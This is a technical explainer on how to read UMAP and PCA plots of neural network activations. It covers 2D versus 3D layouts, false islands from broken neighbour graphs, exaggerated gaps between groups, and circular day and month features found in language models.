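This is good evidence that a 2D UMAP can fail to separate distinct groups. It also shows that a gap can appear in 3D even when the data has no third dimension. The 3D layout happened to match the real clusters, which Herrmann and colleagues could confirm because they already knew what those clusters were. Someone with unlabelled activations would have two conflicting plots and no known clusters to check them against.

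People could not easily see the improvement that DBSCAN found. Herrmann and colleagues plotted the 3D layout along each pair of its axes, and none of the three views showed the clusters well. A still perspective image didn't show the better separation clearly either. They still recommend 3D UMAPs for exploration, arguing that these are more likely to work on complex data and that interactive software lets people rotate them.

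The evidence for this recommendation is fairly thin. They also used 3D UMAPs on real datasets, including images of handwritten digits and clothing, but mainly compared those layouts with the raw data rather than with 2D layouts. And 2D is sometimes enough even for shapes that seem to need three dimensions. Another of their synthetic datasets, Chainlink, consists of two interlocking rings. DBSCAN separated the rings perfectly on a 2D UMAP, because the layout does not have to keep them interlocked.

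### What people see in 3D plots

Researchers in data visualisation have argued for years about whether 3D plots are worth using, and *Measuring and Interpreting the Quality of 3D Projections of High-Dimensional Data* describes the question as still under debate.

The strongest reason for scepticism comes from Sedlmair, Munzner and Tory (2013), in *Empirical Guidance on Scatterplot and Dimension Reduction Technique Choices*. They reduced 75 datasets with four techniques: PCA, a version of PCA that tolerates outliers, multidimensional scaling (MDS, which tries to preserve distances) and t-SNE. They drew each result in three ways: as a 2D plot, a 3D plot the viewer could rotate, and a scatterplot matrix, which is a grid of 2D plots, one for each pair of coordinates. Their matrices could cover up to 15 coordinates.

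This produced 816 plots, with the points coloured by class. Two trained coders rated how clearly each class stood apart, on a scale from 1 to 5. Each coder made 5,460 ratings over about 80 hours, and their ratings agreed closely. The matrix counted as helpful if it improved the rating of at least one class by two points or more over the 2D plot. The 3D plot counted as helpful only if it improved on both the 2D plot and the matrix by the same margin.

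| Technique | 2D was enough | Matrix helped | 3D helped further | No plot showed the classes | Technique did not run |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| PCA | 43 | 18 | 3 | 10 | 1 |
| Robust PCA | 36 | 17 | 4 | 5 | 13 |
| MDS | 47 | 12 | 3 | 11 | 2 |
| t-SNE | 49 | 6 | 0 | 8 | 12 |

The 3D plot helped in only 10 of the 272 cases where the technique ran. When the coders could choose the best 2D plot from any of the four techniques, 2D was enough for 63 of the 75 datasets, and 3D never helped. Sedlmair and colleagues conclude that interactive 3D rarely helps and often hurts, because it takes more time and can make the classes harder to distinguish.

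To give 3D a fair chance, the study included 24 artificial datasets with tangled classes. One had 15 classes entangled in 15 dimensions. PCA and MDS could not separate them in 2D, but t-SNE separated all 15. Like UMAP, t-SNE can rearrange groups freely, so it can separate many groups in fewer dimensions than it would need to preserve all the distances between them.

The study predates UMAP by five years, so its results for t-SNE are the closest guide. For t-SNE, the 3D plots were rated significantly lower than the better of the 2D plot and the scatterplot matrix. However, if a 3D plot was much better than the 2D plot but the matrix was just as good, the study counted the case in favour of the matrix. The counts therefore show how seldom 3D was the only good choice, which is a stricter test than whether it was better than 2D.

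Tian and colleagues included UMAP and compared 2D with 3D directly. They ran their 29 techniques on eight datasets, seven of which had between 8 and 30 dimensions. The eighth, a collection of news texts, had 1,000. They scored the plots from 0 to 1 on three measures:

- Trustworthiness drops when points that are close in the plot are not close in the data.
- Continuity drops when points that are close in the data are not close in the plot.
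- Shepard correlation measures how well the ranking of distances in the plot matches the ranking in the data.

Across all techniques, the third dimension raised the average scores by 0.05, 0.02 and 0.03. The paper describes the gain as negligible for UMAP, which was already among the best techniques in 2D. By eye, the 2D and 3D UMAPs of the wine data showed the same two clusters.

Four experienced data scientists also compared 192 pairs of 2D and 3D plots. The colours showed which measurement varied least around each point, as a clue to what nearby points had in common. The experts found both plots hard to understand in 43 pairs. They judged the two equally good in about 80% of the rest, and the remaining pairs were split roughly evenly between clear preferences for 2D and for 3D.

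One of the cases in favour of 3D was a UMAP of air pollution data. The 2D plot packed the points so tightly that it hid a group with similar levels of sulphur dioxide. In the 3D plot, this group rose above the surface formed by the other points, but it was visible from only two of the three viewpoints that Tian and colleagues show.

### Viewpoint and occlusion

A screen or printed page shows a 3D plot from one direction at a time. Points at different depths can appear in the same spot, and those in front can hide those behind. Sedlmair and colleagues point out that clouds of separate points are among the worst things to view in 3D because they lack the shadows and shading that help people judge the depth of solid objects. The experts in Tian and colleagues' study found outliers easier to spot in 2D, since in 3D an outlier can sit in front of or behind the dense centre of the plot.

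Castelein, Tian and colleagues (2023) argue in *Viewpoint-Based Quality for Analyzing and Exploring 3D Multidimensional Projections* that scores calculated from all three coordinates overstate the quality of what a person sees. They instead scored each view of a 3D plot as a 2D plot, using 1,000 viewpoints spread evenly around each 3D plot. Their tests covered five projection techniques and six datasets.

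For UMAP, no view of a 3D layout beat the corresponding 2D layout on trustworthiness, and few did on continuity. Some views did better on the two measures based on distances. Trustworthiness is the most relevant score here because it penalises layouts that make unrelated points look close, as happens when two groups overlap in a picture. So a single printed view of a 3D UMAP is likely to add false neighbours, even if the groups are separate in the 3D layout.

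Viewpoint mattered less for UMAP than for the other techniques, since many of its views had similar scores. Its 3D layouts are therefore relatively easy to inspect, but even their best views scored no higher than the 2D layout on trustworthiness.

People who can rotate a plot may prefer 3D. Castelein and colleagues asked 22 people to find good views of 3D plots and compare them with 2D plots. On average, the participants gave the claim that 3D shows the structure of data better a rating of 5.94 out of 7. The researchers left UMAP out of this part of the study because its clusters were usually so well separated that finding a good view would have been too easy. The preference for 3D was much weaker for the news texts, which had 1,000 dimensions. The researchers suggest, only as a hypothesis to test, that 3D may be less valuable for data with very many dimensions, which would matter for language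 models.

Castelein and colleagues describe an experiment by Poco and colleagues (2011) in which 12 people answered questions about clusters, such as how many there were and which ones overlapped. They answered 74.4% correctly in 3D and 64.3% in 2D, but took about 50% longer in 3D. The improvement in accuracy was statistically significant for only one task, finding the cluster nearest to a given point.

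### Why the studies disagree

Much of the disagreement comes from differences in what the studies measured. DBSCAN uses all three coordinates at once, so it can detect gaps that aren't visible from any angle. Suppose a 3D layout contains a small ball of points at the centre of a hollow sphere. From every direction, the ball appears to overlap the sphere's front and back surfaces. DBSCAN still separates them because no point in the ball is close to the sphere.

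Scores based on nearest neighbours can also miss a gap because few points lie next to it. Suppose a 2D plot contains two groups of 1,000 points each, which touch along a border with 30 points on either side. Tian and colleagues calculated trustworthiness from each point's seven nearest neighbours, so only the 60 or so points at the border would have false neighbours from the other group. Separating the groups in a third dimension would improve the neighbour lists of about 3% of the points and barely change the average, but it could allow the clustering algorithm DBSCAN to find two correct clusters instead of one merged cluster.

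DBSCAN recovered every cluster in the layout of the "impossible" data, even though the three flat views of it looked poor, so DBSCAN and human viewers can differ widely on the same layout. An oblique angle might have shown viewers more. The choice of data matters too. Herrmann and colleagues found their clearest benefit on a dataset with an unusually complicated arrangement, while Tian and colleagues mostly used tables of measurements with visible clusters. None of these studies used activations from a language model, so they don't show how often the third dimension helps there.

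### When an overlap disappears in 3D

Suppose a researcher collects 2,000 activation vectors from French texts and 2,000 from Italian texts at one layer. The two languages overlap in a 2D UMAP and form separate clumps in a 3D one.

The overlap in 2D is not evidence that the model mixes the two languages at that layer. The plane may not have had enough room to keep the groups apart, or one group may have got stuck on top of the other during optimisation. The same graph also produced a 3D layout in which the languages are separate, so it can be drawn without the overlap.

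A gap between categories in a 3D plot is not by itself evidence of a gap in the activations. UMAP pushes unlinked points apart without a target distance, so groups that touch in the full space can end up with empty space between them. A third dimension also makes it easier to pull groups apart. If the researcher rotated the plot until the colours separated, they chose the most favourable of many views.

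The neighbour graph can help decide between the two plots. With k = 15, each of the 4,000 points has 14 entries in its neighbour list, which makes 56,000 in total. If only a few dozen entries connect French points with Italian ones, the 3D layout represents the graph better, and the 2D overlap was a failure of the layout. If thousands do, the 3D layout has pulled many real neighbours apart.

Even a graph with few connections between the French and Italian vectors would not show how far apart the two groups are. Each vector's nearest neighbours can all be in its own group even when the groups lie side by side. To find the size of the gap, the researcher has to measure distances in the full activation space.

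## What disconnected islands indicate

An island is a group of points with empty space around it. If the plot is faithful, few or no activation vectors lie between that group and the others in the full activation space. The empty space may therefore be a region of low density, where the model rarely produces activations, or a true gap, where it produces none, at least for the prompts in the sample.

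*DCSI* (Gauss, Scheipl and Herrmann, 2025) strictly defines a cluster as a connected region of high density that doesn't touch or overlap any other. Category labels often don't match clusters in this sense. A single category can occupy two clusters, for example. Two categories can also share a cluster. If points cover a square evenly, blue in the left half and red in the right, a straight line separates the colours perfectly, but the points form one cluster. A linear probe (a linear classifier trained to read a label from activation vectors) can therefore be right every time about two categories that have no gap between them.

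### Breaks in the neighbour graph

UMAP pulls together only points that are linked in its neighbour graph, so groups with no links between them tend to form separate islands. Some groups lack links because of the choice of prompts or settings.

Suppose 2,000 prompts each mention a length, from 1 cm to 20 m in steps of 1 cm, and the activation vector moves along a straight line at a steady rate as the length grows. With the default k of 15, each vector has 14 others in its neighbour list, seven on either side except near the ends, and the graph is one long chain. If the 14 prompts from 10.01 m to 10.14 m are left out (0.7% of the total), the 14 nearest neighbours of the 10.00 m vector all come from shorter lengths, and those of the 10.15 m vector all come from longer ones. The graph then splits in two because no link crosses the gap.

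If the researcher had skipped every length between 5 m and 15 m, the graph would also consist of two unlinked pieces, with nothing to distinguish this large omission from the small one. In both cases the gap exists in the point cloud, but it comes from the choice of prompts and would fill in if someone ran the missing ones. A dataset of news articles and computer code could produce the same effect less obviously, because it leaves out the tutorials and bug reports that mix prose with code.

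A larger k makes the chain harder to break. At k = 50, the researcher would have to leave out 49 consecutive prompts to break it. Real activations vary in many directions, so these exact counts won't apply to them, but a small k makes breaks more likely in general. A small k doesn't always cause breaks, though. Herrmann and colleagues ran UMAP with k = 10 on GolfBall, a set of 4,002 points with no clusters, and DBSCAN found a single cluster in the layout at practically every threshold up to 20.

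Identical inputs can also disconnect the graph. If a dataset contains 20 copies of one prompt, their activation vectors are identical, and with k = 15 each copy's neighbour list contains only other copies. Each of these links has the maximum weight of 1. The copies form an island unless some other vector has one of them as a neighbour.

Exact duplicates are easy to create by accident. In GPT- and Llama-type models, each token attends only to itself and earlier tokens. If 500 prompts open with the same instruction, each token of that instruction therefore has the same vector in all 500 prompts at any given layer, apart from rounding. A plot of every token then contains 500 copies of each of these vectors, and each set of copies may form its own island. Templates have a milder version of this effect. Prompts such as "The capital of France is" and "The capital of Spain is" differ in one word,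 so their last-token vectors may be close enough that each prompt's nearest neighbours come from the same template. The resulting islands would show which template each prompt came from.

### Bridges, overlaps and outliers

Herrmann and colleagues ran several tests in which UMAP laid out two-dimensional points in two dimensions, so the distortions can't be due to a lack of dimensions.

In one dataset, a small bridge of points joined two groups, but UMAP split the groups apart at both k = 15 and k = 505. A broken graph is an unlikely cause at k = 505, because every neighbour list then includes 504 other points. The split probably arose in the layout stage. The bridge has few points, so few links hold the groups together, while UMAP keeps pushing points in one group away from randomly drawn points in the other.

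Herrmann and colleagues think it reasonable, when clustering, to treat two groups joined by a bridge as separate clusters. In a study of activations, though, the bridge may be the most interesting part. If the groups were legal and medical texts, for example, the bridge might be malpractice cases. Someone who saw only two islands could conclude that the model represents the two subjects entirely separately.

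UMAP did not split every dataset into islands. Another dataset contained two round groups that overlapped heavily, each with a standard deviation of 1 in every direction and with centres 2 apart. UMAP did not clearly separate them at k = 15, and separated them even less at k = 505. This makes false islands less of a concern. But assigning each point to the nearer centre would still be right about 84% of the time, so a missing island is weak evidence against a distinction.

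UMAP can also hide isolated points. Herrmann and colleagues added two outliers to a pair of clusters, and in a second version they also scattered noise points around them. At k = 15, UMAP moved the outliers and the noise into the clusters, where they were indistinguishable from ordinary members. Herrmann and colleagues suspect that UMAP may be unable to preserve outliers at all, because it links every point to its nearest neighbour at full strength, and they suggest looking for outliers before running UMAP. An activation from a prompt unlike any other in the dataset could therefore end up in the middle of an island, making the island look more uniform than the group it represents.

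### How UMAP changes the size of a gap

*Statistical power for cluster analysis* (Dalmaijer, Nord and Astle, 2020) measured how far UMAP moves groups apart. They simulated datasets of 1,000 observations with 15 features each. Each dataset had two equal groups, three equal groups, or two groups split 90% to 10%. Within a group, every feature followed a normal distribution with a standard deviation of 1. The groups differed in 1, 5, 10 or all 15 features, by 0.3 to 2.1 standard deviations per feature. They also varied how the features correlated, which gave 180 datasets in all.

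They defined the separation of two groups as the distance between their centres,

Δ = √(δ₁² + δ₂² + … + δ₁₅²),

where δᵢ is the difference between the groups on feature i. The values ranged from 0.3 to 8.1. They then laid out each dataset in two dimensions and measured the distance between the same centres in the plot.

UMAP brought the centres closer together when Δ was small and moved them much further apart when it was large. In the paper's results section, the shrinking occurs below 3 and the enlarging above 4, but in the discussion the thresholds are 4 and 5. In one type of dataset, which had three groups with different correlations, UMAP reduced the distance at every separation, which Dalmaijer and colleagues attribute to chance. Multidimensional scaling (MDS) changed the data far less, adding about 1 to the separation across the whole range.

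A separation of 4 is large, but the space between the groups isn't empty. For two round groups of equal size, the density halfway between the centres is still 27% of its peak, and at a separation of 5 it is 9%. UMAP can therefore show a wide blank space where the original data are only sparse.

The turning points can't be applied to other plots, because Dalmaijer and colleagues compared distances in the original data directly with distances in the layout, and the scale of a UMAP layout depends on settings such as min_dist. Their second measure, the silhouette score, doesn't have this problem. It compares each point's distance to the centre of its own cluster with its distance to the nearest other centre. A score of 1 means points sit at their own centres, 0 means they lie midway between two, and researchers often take an average of at least 0.5 as evidence of clusters.

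Dalmaijer and colleagues report silhouette scores for the datasets with two equal-sized groups that had different correlations. Without dimension reduction, no score reached the threshold of 0.5, even at the largest separations. After UMAP, the k-means clusters passed it once the groups differed by 0.8 in each of ten features or by 1.3 in each of five. Those differences put the group centres only about 2.5 and 2.9 apart, and at these distances UMAP generally brought the centres closer together. The groups themselves presumably shrank even more. For round groups 2.5 apart, the density halfway between the centres is still about 87% of its peak, so a plot can show distinct clusters where the original density barely dips.

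Herrmann and colleagues saw a similar effect in two other datasets. One had four groups that almost touched, and the other had two groups separated only by a change in density. In both cases, DBSCAN recovered the groups more accurately after UMAP. UMAP therefore helps with sorting the points into groups, but it exaggerates the size of the gaps between them.

The groups in all of these datasets were real. Dalmaijer and colleagues also tested how often clustering methods find groups in data that have none, but without using UMAP. Their results therefore show how UMAP exaggerates a weak separation, but not how often it creates a separation where none exists.

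### A thousand clusters in a radio receiver

In *Refining Neural Activation Patterns for Layer-Level Concept Discovery in Neural Network-Based Receivers*, Tuononen, Vu and colleagues (2025) examined real activations from DeepRx, a neural network that estimates the transmitted bits from a received radio signal. They wanted to know whether a layer's activations fall into distinct groups that correspond to concepts.

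Each of their about 40,000 simulated signals had known physical properties, called channel parameters. These included the signal-to-noise ratio (signal strength relative to background noise), the speed of the transmitting device, and the delay between echoes. The researchers summarised a layer's activations for each signal and grouped the summaries with HDBSCAN, a variant of DBSCAN that can find clusters of different densities. They did this with and without first applying UMAP.

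Tuononen and colleagues used UMAP to reduce the activations at the network's output block to five dimensions, then clustered them with HDBSCAN. This put about 24,000 signals into 1,176 clusters, which had no clear physical interpretation. Without UMAP, HDBSCAN put about 19,000 signals into 139 clusters, which were easier to interpret because they gathered at the low and high ends of the signal-to-noise range. The researchers suspect that UMAP tore the activation space and so created clusters unrelated to the channel parameters.

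An earlier layer shows how unstable the clusters were. The table gives the number that HDBSCAN found there under different settings:

| Smallest cluster allowed | UMAP to 5 dimensions | UMAP to 10 dimensions | UMAP to 15 dimensions | No UMAP |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 signals | 1,014 | 945 | 1,062 | 8 |
| 9 signals | 2 | 371 | 329 | 6 |
| 13 signals | 218 | 216 | 189 | 2 |
| 15 signals | 2 | 146 | 178 | 2 |
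| 19 signals | 133 | 90 | 2 | 2 |

A small change of settings could turn hundreds of clusters into two when UMAP was used, but without UMAP the count never rose above eight in these rows. The eight clusters were effectively one, since the largest contained 33,063 signals and the others between 5 and 14 each.

Two-dimensional UMAPs of the same layer instead showed a continuous shape along which the signal-to-noise ratio changed gradually. Tuononen and colleagues find this physically plausible, because conventional receivers also adjust smoothly to noise rather than switching to another way of processing at a threshold. If they are right, the thousand clusters are fragments of a continuum. With a minimum cluster size of 5, the clusters in both layers contained about 20 signals each. That is not much more than UMAP's default of 15 neighbours, so HDBSCAN may have been picking up little more than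 local neighbourhoods.

Tearing is only suspected here, because nobody knows the correct clusters for these activations. The result without UMAP isn't a reliable standard either, because it left about half the signals at the output block outside any cluster. But the comparison does suggest that extra dimensions don't prevent tearing, since UMAP used five or more and the number of clusters still increased.

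### Islands that match known groups

Some of the evidence that islands reflect real structure comes from MNIST, a collection of 70,000 images of handwritten digits. Each image has 784 pixels and a label from 0 to 9. Herrmann and colleagues ran the clustering algorithm DBSCAN on the raw pixels and on 3D UMAPs of them. Neither DBSCAN nor UMAP received the labels. They used the adjusted Rand index to measure how closely the clusters matched the digits.

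The plain Rand index, R, is the share of all pairs of images on which the clusters and the labels agree, either because both put the two images together or because both keep them apart. It can be high for a useless result. With ten equally common digits, about 90% of pairs show two different digits, so a clustering that puts every image in a cluster of its own has an R of about 0.90. The adjusted index corrects for this:

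(R − E) / (1 − E),

where E is the value of R that random groupings with the same cluster sizes would produce on average. A perfect match scores 1 and agreement at the level of chance scores 0, which is also the score of the useless clustering. A result worse than chance is negative.

On the raw pixels, the best score for MNIST was 0.00. On the 3D UMAP with k = 10 it was 0.90. The improvement was smaller or less consistent for some of the other datasets:

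| Dataset | Raw data | UMAP, k = 5 | UMAP, k = 10 | UMAP, k = 15 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST digits | 0.00 | 0.69 | 0.90 | 0.87 |
| Clothing images, 10 labels | 0.00 | 0.41 | 0.40 | 0.38 |
| Clothing images, 5 labels | 0.00 | 0.60 | 0.75 | 0.63 |
| Digits drawn with a pen | 0.58 | 0.80 | 0.86 | 0.83 |
| Iris flowers | 0.75 | 0.70 | 0.89 | 0.89 |

A score of 0.90 would be almost impossible if UMAP split the data at random. The gaps in the MNIST layout largely separate different digits, so the neighbour graph must mostly link images of the same digit. Someone who knew nothing about digits could have recovered most of the categories from the islands.

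DBSCAN can miss groups that exist, so its score of 0.00 on raw pixels doesn't show that UMAP created the groups. Herrmann and colleagues simulated three round groups in 100 dimensions, with neighbouring centres 5 standard deviations apart. Two points from the same group are typically 14.1 apart and two points from neighbouring groups 15.0, because most of the distance comes from random variation across the 100 dimensions. DBSCAN needs one distance threshold that joins points within groups but not between them, and its best score was 0.003. Applying a 2D UMAP with k = 5 first improved clustering in this simulation and three similar ones, and made it perfect in three of the four. Activation spaces have far more than 100 dimensions, so the same difficulty could easily arise there.

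However, the adjusted Rand index depends only on which images share a cluster, so it would be 0.90 whether the digits were far apart in pixel space or UMAP had widened a slight dip in density between them. The MNIST result is therefore good evidence that the islands divide the images in the right places, but little evidence of how much empty space lies between the groups in the original data.

The clothing images show that a real division may not match the researcher's labels. Both rows in the table describe the same images and clusters, but the second merges the labels of similar garments, such as pullovers with coats and shirts, or sandals with sneakers and ankle boots. At k = 10, this raised the score from 0.40 to 0.75. A UMAP of activations coloured by ten categories could look like a failure in the same way if its islands correspond to broader categories than the researcher chose.

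All these scores are somewhat inflated because Herrmann and colleagues tried many DBSCAN thresholds and reported the best result, which they could identify only by using the labels. The threshold did not have to be very precise, though, since scores after UMAP stayed above 0.5 over large parts of the range they tried. Gauss and colleagues, who include two of the same researchers, repeated the comparison on a sample of 10,000 MNIST images. The best score rose from 0.10 on the raw pixels to 0.77 on a 3D UMAP projection.

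These scores don't show whether the third dimension contributed to the improvement. Herrmann and colleagues chose 3D layouts because they consider them better for detecting clusters, but neither they nor Gauss and colleagues report a DBSCAN score for a 2D layout of MNIST. A 2D UMAP might have done equally well. The digits 4 and 9 touch in the 2D layout by Gauss and colleagues. The paper doesn't establish whether they separate in 3D, or whether such a gap would reflect the pixels.

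### Size, spacing and position

Because UMAP evens out differences in density, an island's size mostly reflects how many points it contains. If a researcher collects 10,000 legal texts and 1,000 poems, the legal island will probably be larger, even if the poems' activations vary far more.

The gaps between islands are just as hard to interpret, because UMAP has no target distance for groups with no links between them. A gap twice as wide doesn't mean the groups are twice as far apart in the original activations, and neighbouring islands aren't necessarily more alike than distant ones.

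In an extreme case from Herrmann and colleagues, UMAP drew three nested spheres as separate islands side by side, even though the spheres all had the same centre in the original data.

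## What balls, curves and sheets indicate

In a plot without gaps, or within a single island, the remaining evidence is the shape of the connected points. A ball is the hardest shape to interpret because several quite different arrangements of activation vectors can produce one.

### What a ball can contain

A ball may simply mean that the vectors vary at random in every direction, with no structure at the scale of the plot. But it can also be a cluster with more dimensions than the plot can show. Suppose the activations for a set of restaurant reviews vary in ten independent ways, such as tone, price and type of food. Locating a review takes ten coordinates, and the plot has only three, so UMAP can't keep every review next to all of its neighbours and packs them into a rounded mass. Colouring the points by tone may reveal a gradient across the ball, while colouring them by price may produce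 what looks like random speckle, even if the model represents price just as clearly.

UMAP evens out density, so a cloud of points with a dense core and a sparse halo can also become a ball in which core and halo look much the same.

A ball can even contain two groups that a linear probe would separate almost perfectly. For example, suppose 4,000 activation vectors in 4,096 dimensions come half from questions and half from statements. Each class is a round cloud with a standard deviation of 1 in every direction, and the centres are 4 apart. Assigning each vector to the nearer centre would be right about 98% of the time.

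The distances between individual vectors barely reflect this. The average squared distance is 8,192 within a class and 8,208 between the classes, but the squared distances from a typical vector have a standard deviation of about 157. About 58% of a vector's 14 nearest neighbours would belong to its own class, compared with 50% by chance. UMAP would probably draw one ball with the colours mixed. PCA would separate the classes better, because the variance is 5 along the line between the centres and 1 in every other direction. Real activations vary much more in some directions than in others, so the effect on them is probably smaller.

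Overlap in a PCA plot can be just as misleading. *Falsehood and Impossibility Are Different Directions in an AI's Representation of Language* (2026) plots a model's activations at four layers for prompts with four expected labels. The labels did not form four stable clusters, and the model's correct and incorrect judgements overlapped. Yet a classifier predicted the model's own judgement from its activations at layer 17 with a balanced accuracy of 0.92.

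### Spikes inside the ball

The superposition hypothesis, a popular theory of how language models store information, implies that activation space isn't ball-shaped. Under this hypothesis, a model represents more features than it has dimensions by giving them overlapping directions, and each activation is a sum of only a few of these directions.

Suppose a three-dimensional activation space has eight features, each with its own direction. If only one feature can be active at a time, every activation lies on one of eight rays from the origin. If two are active at a time, the activations lie on 28 flat wedges, one for each pair. If three are active at a time, they lie in 56 solid cones, which overlap and fill much of the space.

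A real model would be closer to the case with wedges, because many features are active at once, but far fewer than there are dimensions. If about 100 features are active in 4,096 dimensions, the activations occupy a vast number of roughly 100-dimensional pieces with empty space between them. The midpoint of two activations that share no features would have 200 features active at half strength, which the model would rarely produce on its own.

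A UMAP of such a "spiky" space could easily look like a ball. There are so many possible combinations of 100 features that few activations in a sample of 100,000 would have the same combination. Most links in the neighbour graph would therefore join vectors on different pieces, so the graph would contain little information about the pieces.

However, the theory may be too simple. If most features are inactive on most tokens, a linear probe for one feature should usually give a score near zero, apart from some interference. But probes tend to give scores noticeably different from zero on most tokens. They may be picking up several features at once, or some features may be active nearly all the time.

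### UMAP on pure noise

UMAP can always build a graph, because even random data have nearest neighbours. Suppose 2,000 vectors in 4,096 dimensions have every coordinate drawn independently from a normal distribution with a standard deviation of 1. Two of these vectors are typically 90.5 apart. A typical vector's nearest neighbour is about 87.5 away and its fourteenth nearest is about 88.3 away, so these neighbours are only 2–3% closer than a typical vector.

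The weights in the graph don't show how much closer a vector's fourteen neighbours are than the other vectors. They add up to about 3.9 for each vector, whether the difference is large or small.

With a moderate k, the random links form one connected network with no preferred direction, so the layout tends to be a rough ball. With a small k, the network has fewer links, and chance differences can produce strands and clumps. The UMAP paper, in a passage quoted by Topos Institute, warns that the method can find manifold structure in noise. The risk is greatest for small, noisy samples and falls as the sample grows.

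### Which shapes fit in the plot

A curve or surface fits in a plot if there is a way to draw it without tearing it or making separate parts overlap. Adding a third dimension lets some important shapes fit:

| Shape | Example | Dimensions needed |
|---|---|---|
| Open curve | Temperature | 1 |
| Circle | Month of the year | 2 |
| Sphere | Location on the Earth | 3 |
| Torus (the surface of a doughnut) | Month and hour of the day together | 3 |
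| Klein bottle | A tube whose ends are joined the opposite way round | 4 |

A sphere can't fit in a plane because any continuous way of flattening it puts at least one pair of opposite points in the same place. Similarly, a Klein bottle has to pass through itself in three dimensions, so a 3D plot of activations on a Klein bottle would show a tear or a false crossing even with a perfect algorithm.

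A shape that fits in three dimensions may still have its proportions distorted. Suppose the hour moves an activation round a circle in one plane of the activation space, and the month moves it round a circle in another. The combinations form a torus in four dimensions, on which the circle of months is the same size at every hour. On a doughnut in three dimensions, circles near the hole are shorter than circles round the outside. This difference comes from drawing the torus in 3D, and isn't evidence that the model places the months closer together at some hours.

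### What UMAP does to a curve

Herrmann and colleagues describe UMAP as preserving connected components rather than distances. In favourable cases, it also preserves loops. COIL-20 contains 1,440 photographs of 20 objects, each turned through a full circle, and UMAP keeps many of the resulting loops intact. A loop in a UMAP plot can therefore reflect a real loop in the data, but its length, angles and bends may correspond to little in the data.

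UMAP distorts lengths because it measures distance around each point in a local unit. Suppose a researcher collects an activation vector for every degree from −50 °C to 50 °C, and the vectors are five times as far apart below freezing as above. Except near freezing, UMAP gives the links between vectors almost the same weights as it would if the spacing were even. The two halves of the curve may therefore be about equally long in the plot, even though the model separates temperatures below freezing more widely.

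UMAP can also add bends. For a chain of evenly linked points, the spectral layout from which it starts consists of waves along the chain. If t runs from 0 at one end to 1 at the other, the three coordinates of a 3D start are close to

(cos πt, cos 2πt, cos 3πt),

apart from their scale. Because cos 2πt equals 2·cos² πt − 1, the first two coordinates trace a parabola. A perfectly straight line of activations therefore starts as a horseshoe, with an extra twist in 3D. UMAP then moves the points, but nothing in its loss rewards a straight line for being drawn straight.

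Similarly, a flat circle starts as a hoop bent like the rim of a saddle, because its first two spectral coordinates form a circle and the third rises and falls twice around it. A square sheet also starts as a saddle, because its third coordinate is proportional to the product of the first two. A warped hoop or curved sheet in a 3D plot therefore doesn't necessarily mean that the activations have the same curvature.

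A strip can look like a curve in 2D and a sheet in 3D if it is between two and three times as long as it is wide. The first two spectral coordinates then run along its length and the third runs across it, so the width is visible at the start of the 3D layout but not the 2D one. In longer strips, all three coordinates run along the length. The layout stage may reveal the width later, but it may also squeeze it, as it did with the flat ring that Damrich and Hamprecht tested.

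### Circles for days and months

Some of the best evidence for curved structure in language models comes from PCA and experiments on the models rather than from UMAP. In *Not All Language Model Features Are One-Dimensionally Linear*, Engels, Michaud and colleagues (2025) used SAEs to search for multi-dimensional features in GPT-2 and Mistral 7B. They grouped SAE features whose vectors had high cosine similarity, reconstructed the activations from each group alone, and plotted the results with PCA.

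In GPT-2, the reconstructions for the days of the week, the months and the years of the twentieth century each formed a circle in the right order. The days and months did the same in Mistral 7B. The first principal component usually reflected how strongly the features were active, so the circles appeared on the second and third components, or the third and fourth for years. Engels and colleagues suggest the full shape is best seen as a cone, which looks like a circle from one end.

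The researchers also tested whether these shapes were just unrelated features plotted together. They call a multi-dimensional feature reducible if some rotation splits it into two parts that are statistically independent or are not active together. A round Gaussian ball is reducible because any two perpendicular directions through it are independent, but a circle is not, because knowing one coordinate leaves only two possible values for the other. Real data fit these definitions only roughly, so the researchers ranked 1,000 groups of GPT-2 features from least to most reducible. The three circles ranked 9th, 15th and 28th.

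UMAP could easily have failed to show the circle of days. The activations for each day form a clump at one corner of a heptagon, with nothing between the corners. If the sample contains at least 15 vectors for each day, the neighbour graph may break into seven pieces, with no links between them to keep the days in a ring.

Engels and colleagues tested whether the circle was only seven clumps, one for each day of the week, by giving Mistral 7B phrases such as "very early on Monday" and "very late on Monday". The activations for the early phrases shifted towards the previous day and those for the late phrases towards the next, so positions between the clumps also have a meaning.

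The researchers then tested whether the models use the circles to answer questions such as which day comes two days after Monday. Llama 3 8B correctly answered 29 of 49 questions about days and 143 of 144 about months. Mistral 7B got 31 and 125 right. GPT-2 also has the circles but got only 8 and 10 right, so finding a circle doesn't show that a model can do this arithmetic.

In Llama and Mistral, Engels and colleagues fitted a linear map from the first five principal components to positions on a circle. They then changed the activation for the day in the question to move its position from, say, Monday to Thursday, and replaced the rest of the activation with its average over all the questions. In early layers, this edit changed the answer almost as effectively as replacing the whole activation with one from a question about Thursday. It usually worked better than replacing all five principal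 components.

They also tried positions inside and outside the circle in Mistral. The model's answer depended mainly on the angle, as expected if the angle encodes the day.

The circle found through the SAE could also be used to change the model's answers. Engels and colleagues measured the average gap between the model's scores for the original answer and the new one, where a negative gap means the new answer was ahead. At layer 8 of Mistral, the gap was −2.01 with the plane from the SAE and −2.58 with a circle fitted directly to the activations. When they applied both layer-8 circles at layer 6, the SAE circle still gave a gap of −2.32, while the directly fitted one had almost no effect.

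### Curves spread over many SAE features

Engels and colleagues could not tell why they found so few interpretable shapes like these. *Do Sparse Autoencoders Capture Concept Manifolds?* (Bhalla, Fel and colleagues, 2026) found that grouping SAE features by direction misses many such shapes in Llama 3.1 8B, which may be part of the reason.

The researchers wrote prompts that varied one concept at a time and used PCA to plot the activations at layer 19. Days of the week formed a cycle, and colours formed a bowl-like surface, with hue varying around the bowl and lightness along the other dimension. They then moved activations gradually from the average for one value to the average for the next, such as from Wednesday to Thursday. The model's output probabilities changed smoothly, which is evidence that the model uses the positions between the averages.

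Bhalla and colleagues describe several ways for an SAE to represent a curve:

- In compact capture, the same few features reconstruct every point on the curve, like a small set of coordinates.
- In shattering, different features cover different stretches of the curve and are rarely active together.
- In dilution, many features cover overlapping stretches, and no small group accounts for the whole curve.

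The researchers trained five types of SAE on 500 million tokens and kept only those that explained over 85% of the variance in the activations. Taken together, the curves showed the pattern of dilution. On average, the reconstruction kept improving until it used far more features than the number of dimensions the curve occupies. On the curve representing years, most SAEs had some features for the last digit, each active for one year in every ten, and others for the decade. Goodfire's *Can SAEs Capture Neural Geometry?* describes a temperature curve from the same work, where a feature labelled "Cold weather and its effects" covers one end and a feature for extreme heat covers the other.

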